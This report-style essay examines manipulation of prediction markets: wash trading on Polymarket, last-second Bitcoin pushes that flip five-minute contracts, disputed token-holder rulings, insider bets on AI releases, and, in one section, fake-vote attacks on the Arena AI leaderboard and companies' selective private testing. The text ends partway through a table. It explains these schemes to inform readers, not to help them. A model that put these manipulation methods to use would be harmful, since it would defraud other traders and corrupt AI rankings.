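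The traders behind the big accounts of 2012 and 2024 both bet heavily on the Republican on one platform, and both seemed to keep that candidate's price above what other sources suggested. If Romney had won, Trader B would have made about $13 million, and many people would probably have remembered the trader as a shrewd investor. One-sided betting is also normal. On Intrade, 87% of traders never switched sides, which Rothschild and Sethi attribute largely to wishful thinking. Another account, which nobody accuses of manipulation, risked $2.1 million, almost all of it on Obama, and made $867,000.

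Distinguishing manipulation from ordinary betting takes evidence beyond the price chart. A bettor seeking profit looks for the cheapest price, but Trader B bought Romney contracts where they cost more. Such a bettor also avoids leaving large offers open while news is arriving, because better-informed people will take them. The French trader's spending on polls and the Berlin party's email also help distinguish the cases. Someone who sees only a price on television has none of this evidence, and on most platforms cannot tell whether ten large purchases came from ten people or one.

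That uncertainty makes accusations easy, and more people now watch the markets. The Intercept's *Prediction Markets Have a Lock on the Midterms* (2026) describes the deals that platforms had made with CNN, CNBC and Substack before the November 2026 elections. It also reports that Donald Trump Jr. is a paid adviser to both Polymarket and Kalshi, and that his investment firm had just become a lead investor in Polymarket. Given those ties, a sudden rise in a Republican candidate's price would invite suspicion whatever caused it.

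Manipulated prices may have little effect on voters. *When Predictions Become News* reports that turnout barely changed when researchers told voters that a race was close, or even that the last one had ended in a tie. But Rothschild and Sethi cite a survey experiment with more than 23,000 Dutch voters, in which people were more likely to support a party when the same polls were presented so as to suggest that it was gaining ground. A ten-point jump in price reported on the evening news looks like momentum, so a manipulator might gain more from a sudden rise than from a steady high price.

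### Fake trades and the size of a market

In 2024, Polymarket reported $2.7 billion of bets on the presidential election. Much of this trading was probably fake, according to analyses by the cryptocurrency research firms Chaos Labs and Inca Digital, which Schwartz (2024) described in *Election betting site Polymarket gives Trump a 67% chance of winning*. Platforms and journalists often cite the amount of money traded as evidence that a price is hard to manipulate.

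Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so outsiders can study them. Chaos Labs took the high-volume accounts and removed those that seemed to be doing normal business, such as market making. It then looked for accounts that bought and sold in suspicious proportions, or that traded a lot while holding few shares. It concluded that wash trading made up about a third of the volume in the presidential market and involved about a third of the users. Inca Digital gave no single figure but attributed a "significant portion of the volume" to possible wash trading.

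Both firms also found that Polymarket's total did not match the blockchain. Inca Digital counted about $1.75 billion in transactions. Chaos Labs attributed the difference to Polymarket counting each share as a dollar, whatever its price. A one-cent share in Hillary Clinton, for example, added a dollar to the total. If a third of the $1.75 billion was fake, real trading came to less than $1.2 billion, or about 43% of the advertised figure.

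Outsiders cannot be sure which trades are fake, so these estimates depend on the analysts' criteria. Chaos Labs also sells software for checking data, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem. Still, wash traders had a plausible motive, because Polymarket had reportedly considered issuing a token and cryptocurrency companies often give free tokens to active users.

In New York's old election betting markets, people made wash bets to mislead newspaper readers. Rhode and Strumpf found that wash bets and bluffs had little or no meaningful effect on the odds, though their figures are less clear-cut. After the few such accusations against Republicans in presidential races, the Democrat's price was three to five points below its average for the race, but it had already been falling for several days.

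Genuine volume can also be misleading, because accounts with little money can produce a lot of it. The busiest account on Intrade traded almost four million contracts, about 15% of the total, by selling every candidate at once whenever the prices added up to more than the guaranteed payout. It never had more than $9,877 at risk. Another account took part in 29,000 trades with $737. These traders kept the candidates' prices consistent with each other, but they had far too little money to buy up Trader B's offers. Manipulators also add to volume, as they did during the 2004 plunge, when it jumped a hundredfold.

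Standing offers near the current price are a better guide than trading volume to how much money it takes to move a market. *When Predictions Become News* estimates that in December 2025, moving Kalshi's contract on JD Vance winning the 2028 presidential election from 30 to 33 cents would have taken a little over $30,000. Wash trades add volume without adding standing offers, so a market with twice the volume may cost no more to move.

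### The cases compared

For the 2004 attacks, the table gives the result of buying the shares back immediately and the loss from keeping the position until Bush won.

| Case | Size of move | Duration | Cost to the trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, alleged Republican pushes in presidential races | About 2 points | About a day | Unknown |
| New York, alleged Democratic pushes in presidential races | About 12 points | Two days, then a gradual return | Unknown |
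| Berlin, 1999 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| TradeSports, 13 September 2004 | 13 points | About 45 minutes | Gain of up to $1,600, or loss of about $29,000 |
| TradeSports, 15 October 2004 | 44 points | About 5 minutes | Loss of at least $2,700, or about $23,000 |
| Intrade, 23 October 2012 | 8 points | Brief, exact time unknown | Unknown |
| Intrade, Trader B, 2012 | Unknown part of a 5 to 10 point gap with Betfair | Several days, strongest in the last hours | $6.9 million lost, of which perhaps $1 million to $2 million was overpayment |
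| Polymarket, French trader, 2024 | Unknown share of Trump's rise | Unknown | None, because the bets won |

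## Manipulating what a contract settles on

Someone who manipulates only the price has to hold it against everyone who thinks it is wrong. But suppose the trader in the theory section who paid about $5,600 to move a contract from 30% to 60% can also make the event happen. The roughly 12,500 Yes shares then pay a dollar each, and the expected loss becomes a certain profit of about $6,930. If others push the price back to 30% before the contract settles, they let the trader buy another 12,500 shares on the same terms and double the profit.

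Market depth makes a price more expensive to move, but the cost of changing a result depends on the figure, ranking or decision named in the contract's rules. A deeper market makes changing the result more profitable, because more people are there to take the other side of the manipulator's bets. Once the contract has paid out, nobody can correct the result by trading.

### Betting on a project and working on it

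In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) offered what they believed was the first formal model of the problem. At the time, companies such as Google and Hewlett-Packard were running internal markets to forecast their own business. Employees who bet on whether a project will meet its deadline may also be working on it, which gives them a reason to help it finish on time if they hold Yes shares or to delay it if they hold No shares.

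In the model, every trader can shift the odds of success up or down, at a cost that rises faster as the shift gets bigger. Traders end up working for the side they have bet on. Much of this effort cancels out, but usually not all of it. The same effort moves a probability most when it is near 50%. For example, effort that raises a 50% chance to 60% raises a 90% chance only to about 93%. Of two equally cautious traders, the one whose estimate is closer to 50% therefore tries harder. When the price is below 50%, that trader is the optimist, so the market makes success more likely than it would otherwise be. When the price is above 50%, it is the pessimist, so the market makes success less likely.

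The price in this model reflects all the manipulation of the outcome, so it remains a sensible forecast. But an executive who opens the market to learn whether a deadline will be met also changes the chance of meeting it. Ottaviani and Sørensen expect that the manipulation would also bias the price under less convenient assumptions about traders' attitudes to risk.

The employees in the model partly protect each other, because people on both sides can affect the project and everybody knows it. On a public platform, often only one side can affect the event, and the other side may not know that anybody can.

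### Bitcoin contracts that last five minutes

The clearest evidence of settlement manipulation comes from a Polymarket contract that restarts every five minutes, around the clock. It pays if Bitcoin's price at the end of the five minutes is at or above its price at the start. Until August 2026, each of those prices was a single reading from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Macey and Enriques point out that a contract's own market has no official closing price to rig, but this contract used one from the Bitcoin market.

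Anybody holding the contract could buy or sell Bitcoin just before the final reading to change the result. This could be profitable even though the Bitcoin market is much larger than the market for the contract. In a typical five-minute window, traders exchanged about 105,000 one-dollar shares on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. But Bitcoin typically moved less than 0.07% in that time, and a manipulator only has to trade in the last few seconds. When the price is close to where it started, a shift of a few hundredths of a percent decides who gets paid.

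Dai and colleagues compared Binance trading from July to early October 2025, before Polymarket offered such short contracts, with the eight weeks after the five-minute contract launched on 12 February 2026. The figures here are from the 23 November 2026 version of their paper, and earlier versions have different ones. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each window was about 50% larger, relative to the rest of the window. The increase was almost four times as large in the roughly 6% of windows that were still close to even. Within ten seconds after the close, about a quarter of the last price move reversed in those windows and about a tenth in the others, whereas a move caused by real news would have lasted.

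To see whether the pushes worked, they picked out the tenth of windows (1,613) with the largest final imbalance relative to the same window's normal level, which meant a cutoff of about 16 times that level. When a push in these windows went against a side that Polymarket traders had priced at 90% or more, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in ordinary windows. A share bought for five cents that wins one time in three returns almost seven times its cost on average, before the expense of the push.

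These numbers alone do not prove intent. The method labels a tenth of all windows as manipulated regardless of what the traders were doing, and any large burst of late trading will sometimes flip a result, even if the buyer doesn't know the Polymarket contract exists. The main evidence for manipulation is that the bursts grew when the contract appeared and were largest where they could change the payout, and that part of the price move then reversed.

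The Bitcoin trading doesn't look like innocent hedging. A dealer who has sold many Yes shares loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can offset that risk by buying Bitcoin. But a dealer has almost nothing to hedge once one side is nearly certain to win, and late pushes overturned many bets that had reached that point. The dealers' exposure also built up over the whole five minutes, while the Bitcoin trading came in the last ten seconds.

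Dai and colleagues used Polymarket's public trading record to look for the traders who profited. They labelled a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five of the manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. Together they made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows, where ordinary traders lost $7.6 million, and roughly broke even in the rest. Because the rule selects wallets that made money, some of the $8.2 million may be luck. The rule also leaves out any manipulator who lost money or made less than $2,000.

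In the model, honest buyers of the contract lose even in windows where nobody pushes the Bitcoin price. Everyone can see that someone has bought Yes shares, but not whether the buyer is a manipulator. Bitcoin dealers therefore treat a late purchase of Bitcoin as a possible push and raise their price less. This slightly lowers the closing price, which hurts everyone who holds Yes. Only a manipulator can make up the difference, by pushing the price up.

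### What happened after the rule changed

Dai, Jia and Yu posted the first version of their paper on 30 June 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it two weeks later. On 30 July Polymarket announced that it would settle the contracts on averages. The five-minute contract settled on the average price over 30 seconds for a week, then over 60 seconds from 14 August. Pushing the price for the last ten seconds moves a 60-second average a sixth as much as it moves a single reading.

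Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with the 79 days from 14 August. The extra imbalance in the last 10 seconds fell from 30% to 13%, and it was no longer larger in windows close to even. The remaining late trading moved Bitcoin's price no more than late trading had before the contracts existed. The table shows how often the underdog won, with and without a late push in its favor. The chances in the table are Polymarket's prices 10 seconds before the close under the old rule and 60 seconds before it under the new one.

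| Favorite's chance before the close | Single reading, no push | Single reading, push for underdog | 60-second average, no push | 60-second average, push for underdog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 24% |
| 60–70% | 29% | 68% | 33% | 16% |
| 70–80% | 18% | 54% | 24% | 23% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 54% | 13% | 12% |
| 90–100% | 1% | 34% | 2% | 3% |

The single-reading columns cover February to April, and the averaging columns cover August to October. Under the new rule, a late burst for the underdog no longer helped it, and in the closest windows the underdog won less often than usual, the opposite of what a manipulator would want. About 6% of windows still passed the old test for a push, compared with 10% just before the change, so part of what the test had caught earlier was probably ordinary trading.

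The same profit rule, applied to the 79 days before the change, identified 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. After the change, only 323 of them still traded the contract, and they made $8,000 in such windows. Profits would also have fallen if these wallets had merely been lucky, so the win rates in the table are better evidence than the profits. Manipulators could have spread their trades over the full minute, but Dai and colleagues found little sign that they had.

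Longer contracts also seem harder to manipulate. Polymarket's 15-minute Bitcoin contract once used the same single reading, but the late imbalance rose by only about 7% at its closes, and the price did not fall back afterwards. After 15 minutes, Bitcoin has usually moved too far from its starting price for one late trade to change the outcome. A later section covers averaging as a general rule for market design.

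### Rulings by token holders

Many contracts settle on a judgment rather than a number a computer can read, such as the price of Bitcoin. On Polymarket, the people who decide disputed outcomes may own shares in the contract. According to *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, someone reports the outcome after the event or the deadline to UMA, a cryptocurrency project that supplies facts to blockchain programs. Anyone can dispute the report during a set period, and holders of UMA's tokens vote on the disputes.

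Most contracts never reach a vote, because users dispute only about 1.5% of proposed results, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). A vote takes two to four days, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens. The designers intended that buying enough tokens to force a false result would cost more than anyone could win by doing so.

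That protection weakens if a few people already own most of the votes. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how blockchain prediction markets work, found that the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of votes and the largest 13 more than 65%, enough to pass a ruling. It also points out that the payments reward voters for agreeing with the majority, not for being right. This usually leads to correct rulings, because the truth is the obvious answer to agree on. But a voter who expects the biggest holders to back a false answer has a reason to back it too.

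The best-known dispute concerned a 2025 contract on whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's mineral deal before April. The contract settled as Yes even though there was no agreement as the deadline approached. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that traders had put $7 million into the market. When someone challenged the result, a large token holder voted for Yes and the result stood. The holder allegedly used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, about 25% of the votes, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market*. Polymarket conceded that the contract had settled "against the expectations of our users" but refused refunds.

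A quarter of the votes is well short of the share needed to pass a ruling, so other voters must have agreed with the large holder or followed along. The holder's motive also can't be inferred from the voting share. The holder may have wanted to win a bet or misread the evidence. Outsiders can check for the more serious conflict by matching voters' wallets with those of Polymarket traders, as the Wall Street Journal did in May 2026. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the Journal linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result. The Defiant adds that in most disputes the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes.

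Most rulings may be correct even though voting is concentrated. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave five AI models the rules of 259 disputed contracts and let them search for information published before each vote. The models agreed with the token holders in 71% to 90% of cases. Agreement is a rough test of accuracy, since the models and the voters could have made the same mistake, and a disagreement may only mean that the question was unclear. Still, if token holders routinely ruled for their own bets against the evidence, a model with no bets would probably disagree more often.

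Disputes are also becoming more common. In April 2026, UMA voters settled 230 contracts with more than $1 billion of trading, up from 79 contracts six months earlier, according to Outlook Money. Many disputes are about the meaning of a single word. A contract on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit drew more than $200 million of trading and ended in disagreement over whether a dark jacket and trousers without a tie counted as one. In June 2026, a $345 million contract on peace with Iran stalled because an interim agreement might not meet its requirement of "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

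Contracts on AI use words that are at least as vague. If one laboratory stops one training run for two weeks, somebody has to decide whether that is a "pause", and on Polymarket the people deciding could own Yes or No shares. Clearer drafting may not prevent all such disputes. Wen and colleagues asked models to predict from the written rules alone which contracts would be disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that disputes arise mainly from conflicting or late evidence about events, although better readers than these models might find more warning signs in the rules.

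### Changing a leaderboard

The monthly "best model" contracts seem safer from disputes because they settle on a public ranking, but anyone who can change the ranking can change the result. According to the rules reproduced by Polymarket Explorer, the contract on the best model at the end of 2026 settles on one reading of Arena's text ranking at noon on 31 December. The Bitcoin contract also used a single reading, but votes accumulate in a ranking over weeks, so a last-minute burst of votes should move it much less than a late purchase moves the price of Bitcoin.

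The rules also require turning off "style control", Arena's adjustment for features such as the length and formatting of answers. A model can therefore score higher with answers that merely look good, and traders have to forecast that effect too.

Arena hides the names of the two models from the person comparing their answers, partly so that fans can't vote for a favorite. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that even with the names hidden, roughly a thousand dishonest votes could move a chosen model up the ranking or a rival down in an offline simulation of the site. The estimate assumes no bot protection or other defenses, so it does not apply directly to the live site.

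Huang and colleagues worked with Arena's developers to make attacks harder. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast users can vote, and a system to detect malicious users. In 2025 the developers were adding login requirements and tests to tell humans from bots. According to the researchers' analysis, these measures make an attack substantially more expensive. Under US law, exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". However, the safety of Kalshi's and Polymarket's contracts on the ranking depends on Arena, which neither company runs.

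For an ordinary bettor, the possible winnings have often been too small to justify manipulating the ranking. By June 2026, 89 traders had exchanged only about $10,000 in the end-of-year contract. An AI company has a much bigger incentive, because first place on Arena is good publicity whether or not anyone bets on it. A company that distorted the ranking for publicity would also change the payout of every contract on it, even if the company owned no shares.

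Companies can improve their leaderboard position without casting false votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers at Cohere Labs, Princeton and MIT accused Arena of favoring large companies. The Decoder reported that they examined at least two million comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best. Meta tested at least 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten in early 2025. In the researchers' experiments, submitting ten nearly identical versions could raise the best score by about 100 points.

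Part of such a gain is luck. If a model's measured score has a typical random error of ten points, the highest score among ten identical versions will be about 15 points too high on average, and the highest among 27 about 20 points too high. A company that publishes the highest score would get credit for an improvement that doesn't exist.

Arena rejected the findings. It said that its rankings include only the model that a company finally releases, not the private tests, and that the simulations wrongly treated all versions as equally good. If the released model starts from fresh votes, lucky scores from private testing should fade, but the company could still gain by releasing the version that voters actually like best. Arena considers this legitimate because it helps companies build what people prefer. Cohere, which led the study, is an AI developer that competes with the companies it criticized.

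The Llama 4 case shows that a company's leaderboard ranking can be much higher than its public model would earn. Meta acknowledged deploying a chatbot optimized for Arena, and the ordinary version did much worse when the company submitted it. A trader who had bet on the top-ranked company would have cared only about the version on the leaderboard, but someone using the price to judge which company had the best public model would have been misled, even though every vote was genuine.

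The private tests create another problem for traders, because companies may learn roughly where a model will rank before the public does. The next section covers employees who trade on such knowledge.

### When the company decides the result

A company can change the outcome of a release-date contract by launching its model a day before or after the deadline, without hacking anything or outvoting anyone. Under Kalshi's terms, the company's own statement then settles the contract. Averaging doesn't prevent this, because a launch is a single decision, not a series of readings.

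Most companies would lose more by delaying an important product than they could win on a thinly traded contract, so an individual is more likely to manipulate the outcome. A manager who has bought No shares could ask for another week of safety testing, and few colleagues would find that suspicious. This is the project-deadline problem that Ottaviani and Sørensen modelled, except that the outsiders who hold Yes shares, and whose losses fund the manager's profit, have no way to speed up the launch.

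Contracts that settle on announcements may be even easier to manipulate. Kalshi's AGI contract requires only an official announcement, so a company seeking attention could decide the result with a press release. Announcing a brief pause in training might be almost as easy, though it could worry investors. In both cases, the company would mainly be risking its reputation, and it is hard to say how much it would care about that.

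None of these studies or news reports describes anyone changing the result of an AI contract to win a bet, but that is only weak evidence that nobody has. Dai, Jia and Yu had about 16,000 Bitcoin contracts in eight weeks, a detailed record of trading on Binance, and a public ledger of every winner. By contrast, a monthly leaderboard contract settles twelve times a year and a release-date contract settles once, so a rigged result could easily be mistaken for an upset.

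## Trading by employees of AI companies

An employee who knows when a model will launch can win a bet on the date without influencing anything. Many colleagues may also know the date, while the traders on the other side of the bet are guessing. At least one AI company has confirmed that an employee used such knowledge to bet, and trading records contain many more bets that look suspicious.

### Bets on OpenAI's plans

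In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee over bets on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the story at length. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's CEO of applications, had told staff that the person "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI did not release the employee's name or details of the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether the bets moved prices.

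The other evidence about OpenAI comes from Polymarket's public trading record, which shows each wallet's trades but not its owner. In December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and The Information found that four of the accounts had together made over $13,000.

Unusual Whales, a financial data company, looked at bets on OpenAI going back to March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades. The bets were about the release dates of products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, and about Sam Altman's job. Two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, a new wallet bet on his return, made more than $16,000 and never traded again. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in October 2025, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486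 on the right outcome.

These bets have innocent explanations too. By the time of the Altman bet, the press was already reporting talks about his return. Gizmodo's *Tracking Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Turning Into a Business* reports that a trader with a new wallet bet $40,000 that the browser would launch by the end of the month and made $7,000. The trader therefore paid an average of about 85 cents a share, so other traders already thought a launch very likely.

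### Why a flagged wallet proves little

Screens for insider trading score each bet on how much it resembles one that an insider would make. Unusual Whales considered the age of the account, its trading history and the size of the stake. A more elaborate screen by Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, covered more than 93,000 Polymarket contracts from February 2024 to February 2026. For each wallet in each contract, it combined five signals:

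- how large the bet was compared with other traders' bets
- how large it was compared with the same trader's other bets
- how much money it made
- how soon before the event the trader placed it
- how one-sided the trading was

The screen flagged 210,718 combinations of wallet and contract, and 69.9% of those that had settled made money. In a March 2026 summary of the work, Mitts and Ofir described the $143 million of profit as "almost certainly a lower bound". According to Macey and Enriques, their August version no longer presents that figure as a measure of insider trading.

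A high win rate means little without the prices paid. A bettor who buys only 75-cent shares should win about 75% of the time without any inside knowledge. In the August version, the flagged traders held the winning side 75.0% of the time, while the prices they had paid implied 74.4%, so as a group they barely beat the odds. The highest-scoring bets made about $172 million more than their prices implied, but the screen counts profit as a sign of suspicion, so it would pick out lucky traders as well as informed ones. The same caution applies to Insider Finder, a tool that posts suspected insider trades on X. Gizmodo reports that about 85% of those trades won, but not what prices the traders paid.

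Insiders are also rare, so even an accurate screen mostly flags other people. Suppose 10,000 wallets bet on model releases and 20 of them belong to insiders. If a screen catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (about 100 wallets), only about 15% of the flagged wallets belong to insiders. Thirteen new wallets on the same side are better evidence than one, but a single person can open all 13, or several people can act on the same rumor.

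Estimates of how common insider trading is depend heavily on the method. Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues looked for implausibly good records, suspicious timing and purchases made with little regard to price, and found 967 likely insiders among roughly 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, who accounted for about 0.2% of trading volume and 1.3% of profits. Mitts and Ofir point out that looking for a strong record can miss someone who knows one thing and bets on it once, which would describe many employees who know a launch date. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports a 52% win rate for longshot bets in military markets, which suggests that leaks may be much more common there. None of these estimates is specific to AI contracts.

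### The case against a Google engineer

The best-documented accusation against an employee of an AI developer concerns bets on Google's "Year in Search", an annual list of popular searches, rather than bets on AI. On 27 May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer at Google, over these bets. Traders could bet, for example, on who would be the most-searched person of 2025.

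The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that Spagnuolo looked up the unpublished results in an internal tool and traded on them on Polymarket as "AlphaRaccoon". The account allegedly risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million between 15 October and 4 December 2025. One of its winning bets was on the singer D4vd, whom most traders gave almost no chance of coming first. Prosecutors charged Spagnuolo with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and the CFTC filed a civil suit the same day, but the allegations remain unproven.

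Blockchain records alone did not connect the account to a person. According to InGame, investigators traced about $150,000 from a linked wallet to a payment account opened in Spagnuolo's name with an Italian identity card. The complaint also relies on timing, since the alleged searches inside Google came shortly before the trades, according to the law firm Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). Outside analysts of OpenAI bets have neither payment account records nor internal company records.

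Google put Spagnuolo on leave and said the tool was open to all employees (Allyn 2026, *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*). If AI companies share launch plans as widely, many more people than the team building the model could be insiders.

Spagnuolo entered no plea at the first court appearance and left custody on a $2.25 million bond, according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026). On 2 September the defense asked the court to dismiss the charges. News outlets do not appear to have reported a ruling by early December.

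### What the law forbids

In the US, the CFTC's Rule 180.1 forbids trading on material nonpublic information when the trader breaches a duty to whoever entrusted them with it. An engineer who has promised to keep a launch date secret and then bets on it would probably break the rule. An outsider who spots the name of an unreleased model in a company's public code owes the company no such duty and can bet legally, even if the information is just as good.

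In his motion, Spagnuolo argues that his bets were not "swaps", the kind of financial contract that the CFTC regulates, and that the US has no authority over an Italian citizen betting from Switzerland on a foreign platform, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), which draws on WIRED's reporting. He also argues that the search data had no commercial value to Google, which bears on the wire fraud charge because that offense requires a scheme to obtain money or property. He does not flatly deny trading on internal information.

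An AI company could probably show the commercial value of a launch date more easily than Google can show that of its search rankings, because rivals could use an early warning to time their own releases. The other two arguments would also apply to AI contracts. If bets on company announcements aren't swaps, the commodities fraud charge fails whatever the bets are about. If US law doesn't reach foreign trades, an employee in Zurich may face less legal risk than a colleague in San Francisco. Goldstein, Murphy and Benjamin (2026), in *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*, call the limited reach of US law a threshold issue for such prosecutions.

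An earlier case may determine first whether prediction market contracts are swaps. In April 2026 prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, a US Army special forces soldier, with using classified information to make more than $400,000 from bets on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He was due to stand trial in New York in December (Tupikova 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*), and whether the contracts are swaps remained open for the trial.

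An employer can dismiss someone for breaking its rules, as OpenAI did, whatever the courts decide. The Information reported in December 2025 that more companies were extending their bans on using confidential information to trade shares to cover prediction markets.

### Do insiders improve the forecast?

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, once presented insider trading as a benefit, telling Axios that the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market" (quoted in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*). Macey and Enriques make a more careful version of the argument. They think the law should punish breaches of duty, but that insider trading does less damage in prediction markets than in the stock market. Companies raise money through the stock market and households keep their savings there, whereas a prediction market's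 only useful product is its price, which informed trading usually improves.

Insider trading may make prices more accurate too late to be useful. A policymaker gains little from a model-release price that becomes accurate 40 hours before the launch. Insiders have reason to buy quietly and shortly before the news, since they gain less once the price has risen. Before the US and Israeli strike on Iran in February 2026, one suspected insider began buying 71 minutes before the news broke, when prices implied only a 17% chance of a strike. In the Maduro contract, the suspected insider paid an average of 7.4 cents a share, and Macey and Enriques, citing Mitts and Ofir, note that the bets had no noticeable effect on the price.

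Markets also don't seem to need insiders to be accurate. The small group of skilled traders described in the first section rely mostly on public information, and Gómez-Cram and colleagues found that they traded in an average of 78 markets each. In separate research, also on contracts about company results, the same researchers found that prediction markets correctly predicted 78% of earnings outcomes a day in advance, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts, according to City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*. Some of that advantage could still come from leaks.

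Insiders can also make trading more expensive for everyone else. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of launching before a deadline, and a dealer offers to buy Yes shares at 39 cents and sell them at 41. If one buyer in ten knows that the launch is on schedule, the shares the dealer sells are worth 46 cents on average (10% × 100 + 90% × 40). If one seller in ten knows of a delay, the shares the dealer buys are worth only 36. To avoid losing money, the dealer must buy at 36 and sell at 46. If the higher cost drives away half of the ordinary traders, the dealer must widen the quotes again, to about 33 and 51.

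Macey and Enriques accept that insiders can drive casual bettors away. In their view, a casual bettor who leaves loses some entertainment, and they expect platforms to deal with the problem because platforms earn fees from trading. But casual bettors supply about 70% of the volume in the data the two cite, so if these bettors left, the skilled traders who profit from their losses would have less reason to stay. Platforms haven't always discouraged insiders. Polymarket gave a $25,000 grant to the developer of Insider Finder, whose followers copy the trades it flags. It is still unclear how many casual bettors leave because of insiders, and therefore how accuracy is affected in the long run.

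The argument for tolerating insider trading is weaker for AI contracts than for prediction markets in general. Macey and Enriques make an exception for contracts on specific corporate events, such as a merger, because trading on them can reveal a company's plans to its competitors. They say trading in such contracts may deserve the same scrutiny as trading in the company's shares. Trading in a contract on a new model's release date can also reveal a company's plans.

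### Leaks, bluffs and copies

When the price of an AI contract jumps without any news, an employee may have bought on inside knowledge. Others may also have bought because they thought they had spotted an employee. Allyn reports that while AlphaRaccoon was betting, Discord users were telling each other to check the account before placing their own bets. Ten purchases that copy one bet contain no more information than that bet, though on a price chart they look the same as ten independent purchases. If the first buyer was just a confident gambler, the copies contain almost no information.

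Copying also makes bluffing more profitable. In the earlier example of an automated market, a manipulator paid about $5,600 to push a contract from a correct 30% to 60%, at an expected loss. Suppose the manipulator uses a new wallet two days before a deadline, and followers who suspect a leak push the price up to 70%. The manipulator can then sell all the shares for a total of about $6,930, which lowers the price to 40% and yields a profit of more than $1,300. Macey and Enriques allow for this exception to their view that price manipulation usually defeats itself. The scripted robot in Veiga and Vorsatz's experiment made money in much the same way.

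Nobody seems to have documented an AI employee sending a false signal of this kind. The suspected insiders in these cases all bet correctly. But screens for profitable bets would miss a bluffer who lost money on the contract and gained elsewhere, for example by misleading a competitor about a launch. In the experiment by Deck and colleagues, manipulators who knew the true answer made the price nearly useless to observers.

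The closest real case that Macey and Enriques discuss comes from the stock market. In June 2026 a jury convicted Andrew Left, the founder of Citron Research, of a scheme to manipulate share prices through the media. Prosecutors had accused Left of publishing recommendations while making trades that contradicted them. An AI executive could do the same by hinting at a launch on social media while selling Yes shares.

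The likelihood of a leak depends on what employees could know. In the last week of a release-date contract, many employees may know the answer, so a sudden price rise is more likely to reflect real information. Staff who have seen private test scores have an advantage in a leaderboard contract, but they still don't know what rivals will release. No employee knows whether AGI will arrive by a date several years away, so a large purchase from a new wallet is weak evidence of the outcome, even if an employee made it.

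## Automated traders

A growing share of trading comes from software that runs day and night. A program that forecasts accurately could reverse a manipulator's effect on the price within seconds, but one that treats price changes as new information might leave the price distorted or distort it further.

### Kinds of program and their share of trading

Arbitrage programs look for inconsistent prices, such as a Yes share and a No share that together cost less than a dollar. Market-making programs offer to buy and sell the same share and earn the spread. Copy-trading programs repeat the trades of other accounts, which is easy on Polymarket because every wallet's trades are public, as Sacra's *Agentic Trading Demands Unified API* explains. The newest programs are language-model agents that search the web for news about an event, estimate its probability and decide what to buy.

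Platforms don't publish lists of automated accounts, so researchers infer automation from behavior. The broadest count, *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) by the blockchain data company Bitquery, covers every trade from September 2025 to mid-August 2026. Bitquery called a wallet automated if, in some month, it placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. Of 2.3 million wallets, 12,685 met this definition, but they made 63% of the trades and accounted for 28% of the money.

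*Faster, Shorter, More Automated* (Armani, 2026) studied Polymarket's contracts on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall, using trades from mid-February to mid-March 2026. Kalshi has no public ledger, but *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) groups traders in Kalshi's election markets by how often they traded. The busiest group may include very active people, so it is only a rough proxy for automation.

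| Market | Test for automation | Share of trading |
|---|---|---|
| All Polymarket contracts (Bitquery) | Orders around the clock, typically under a minute apart | 28% |
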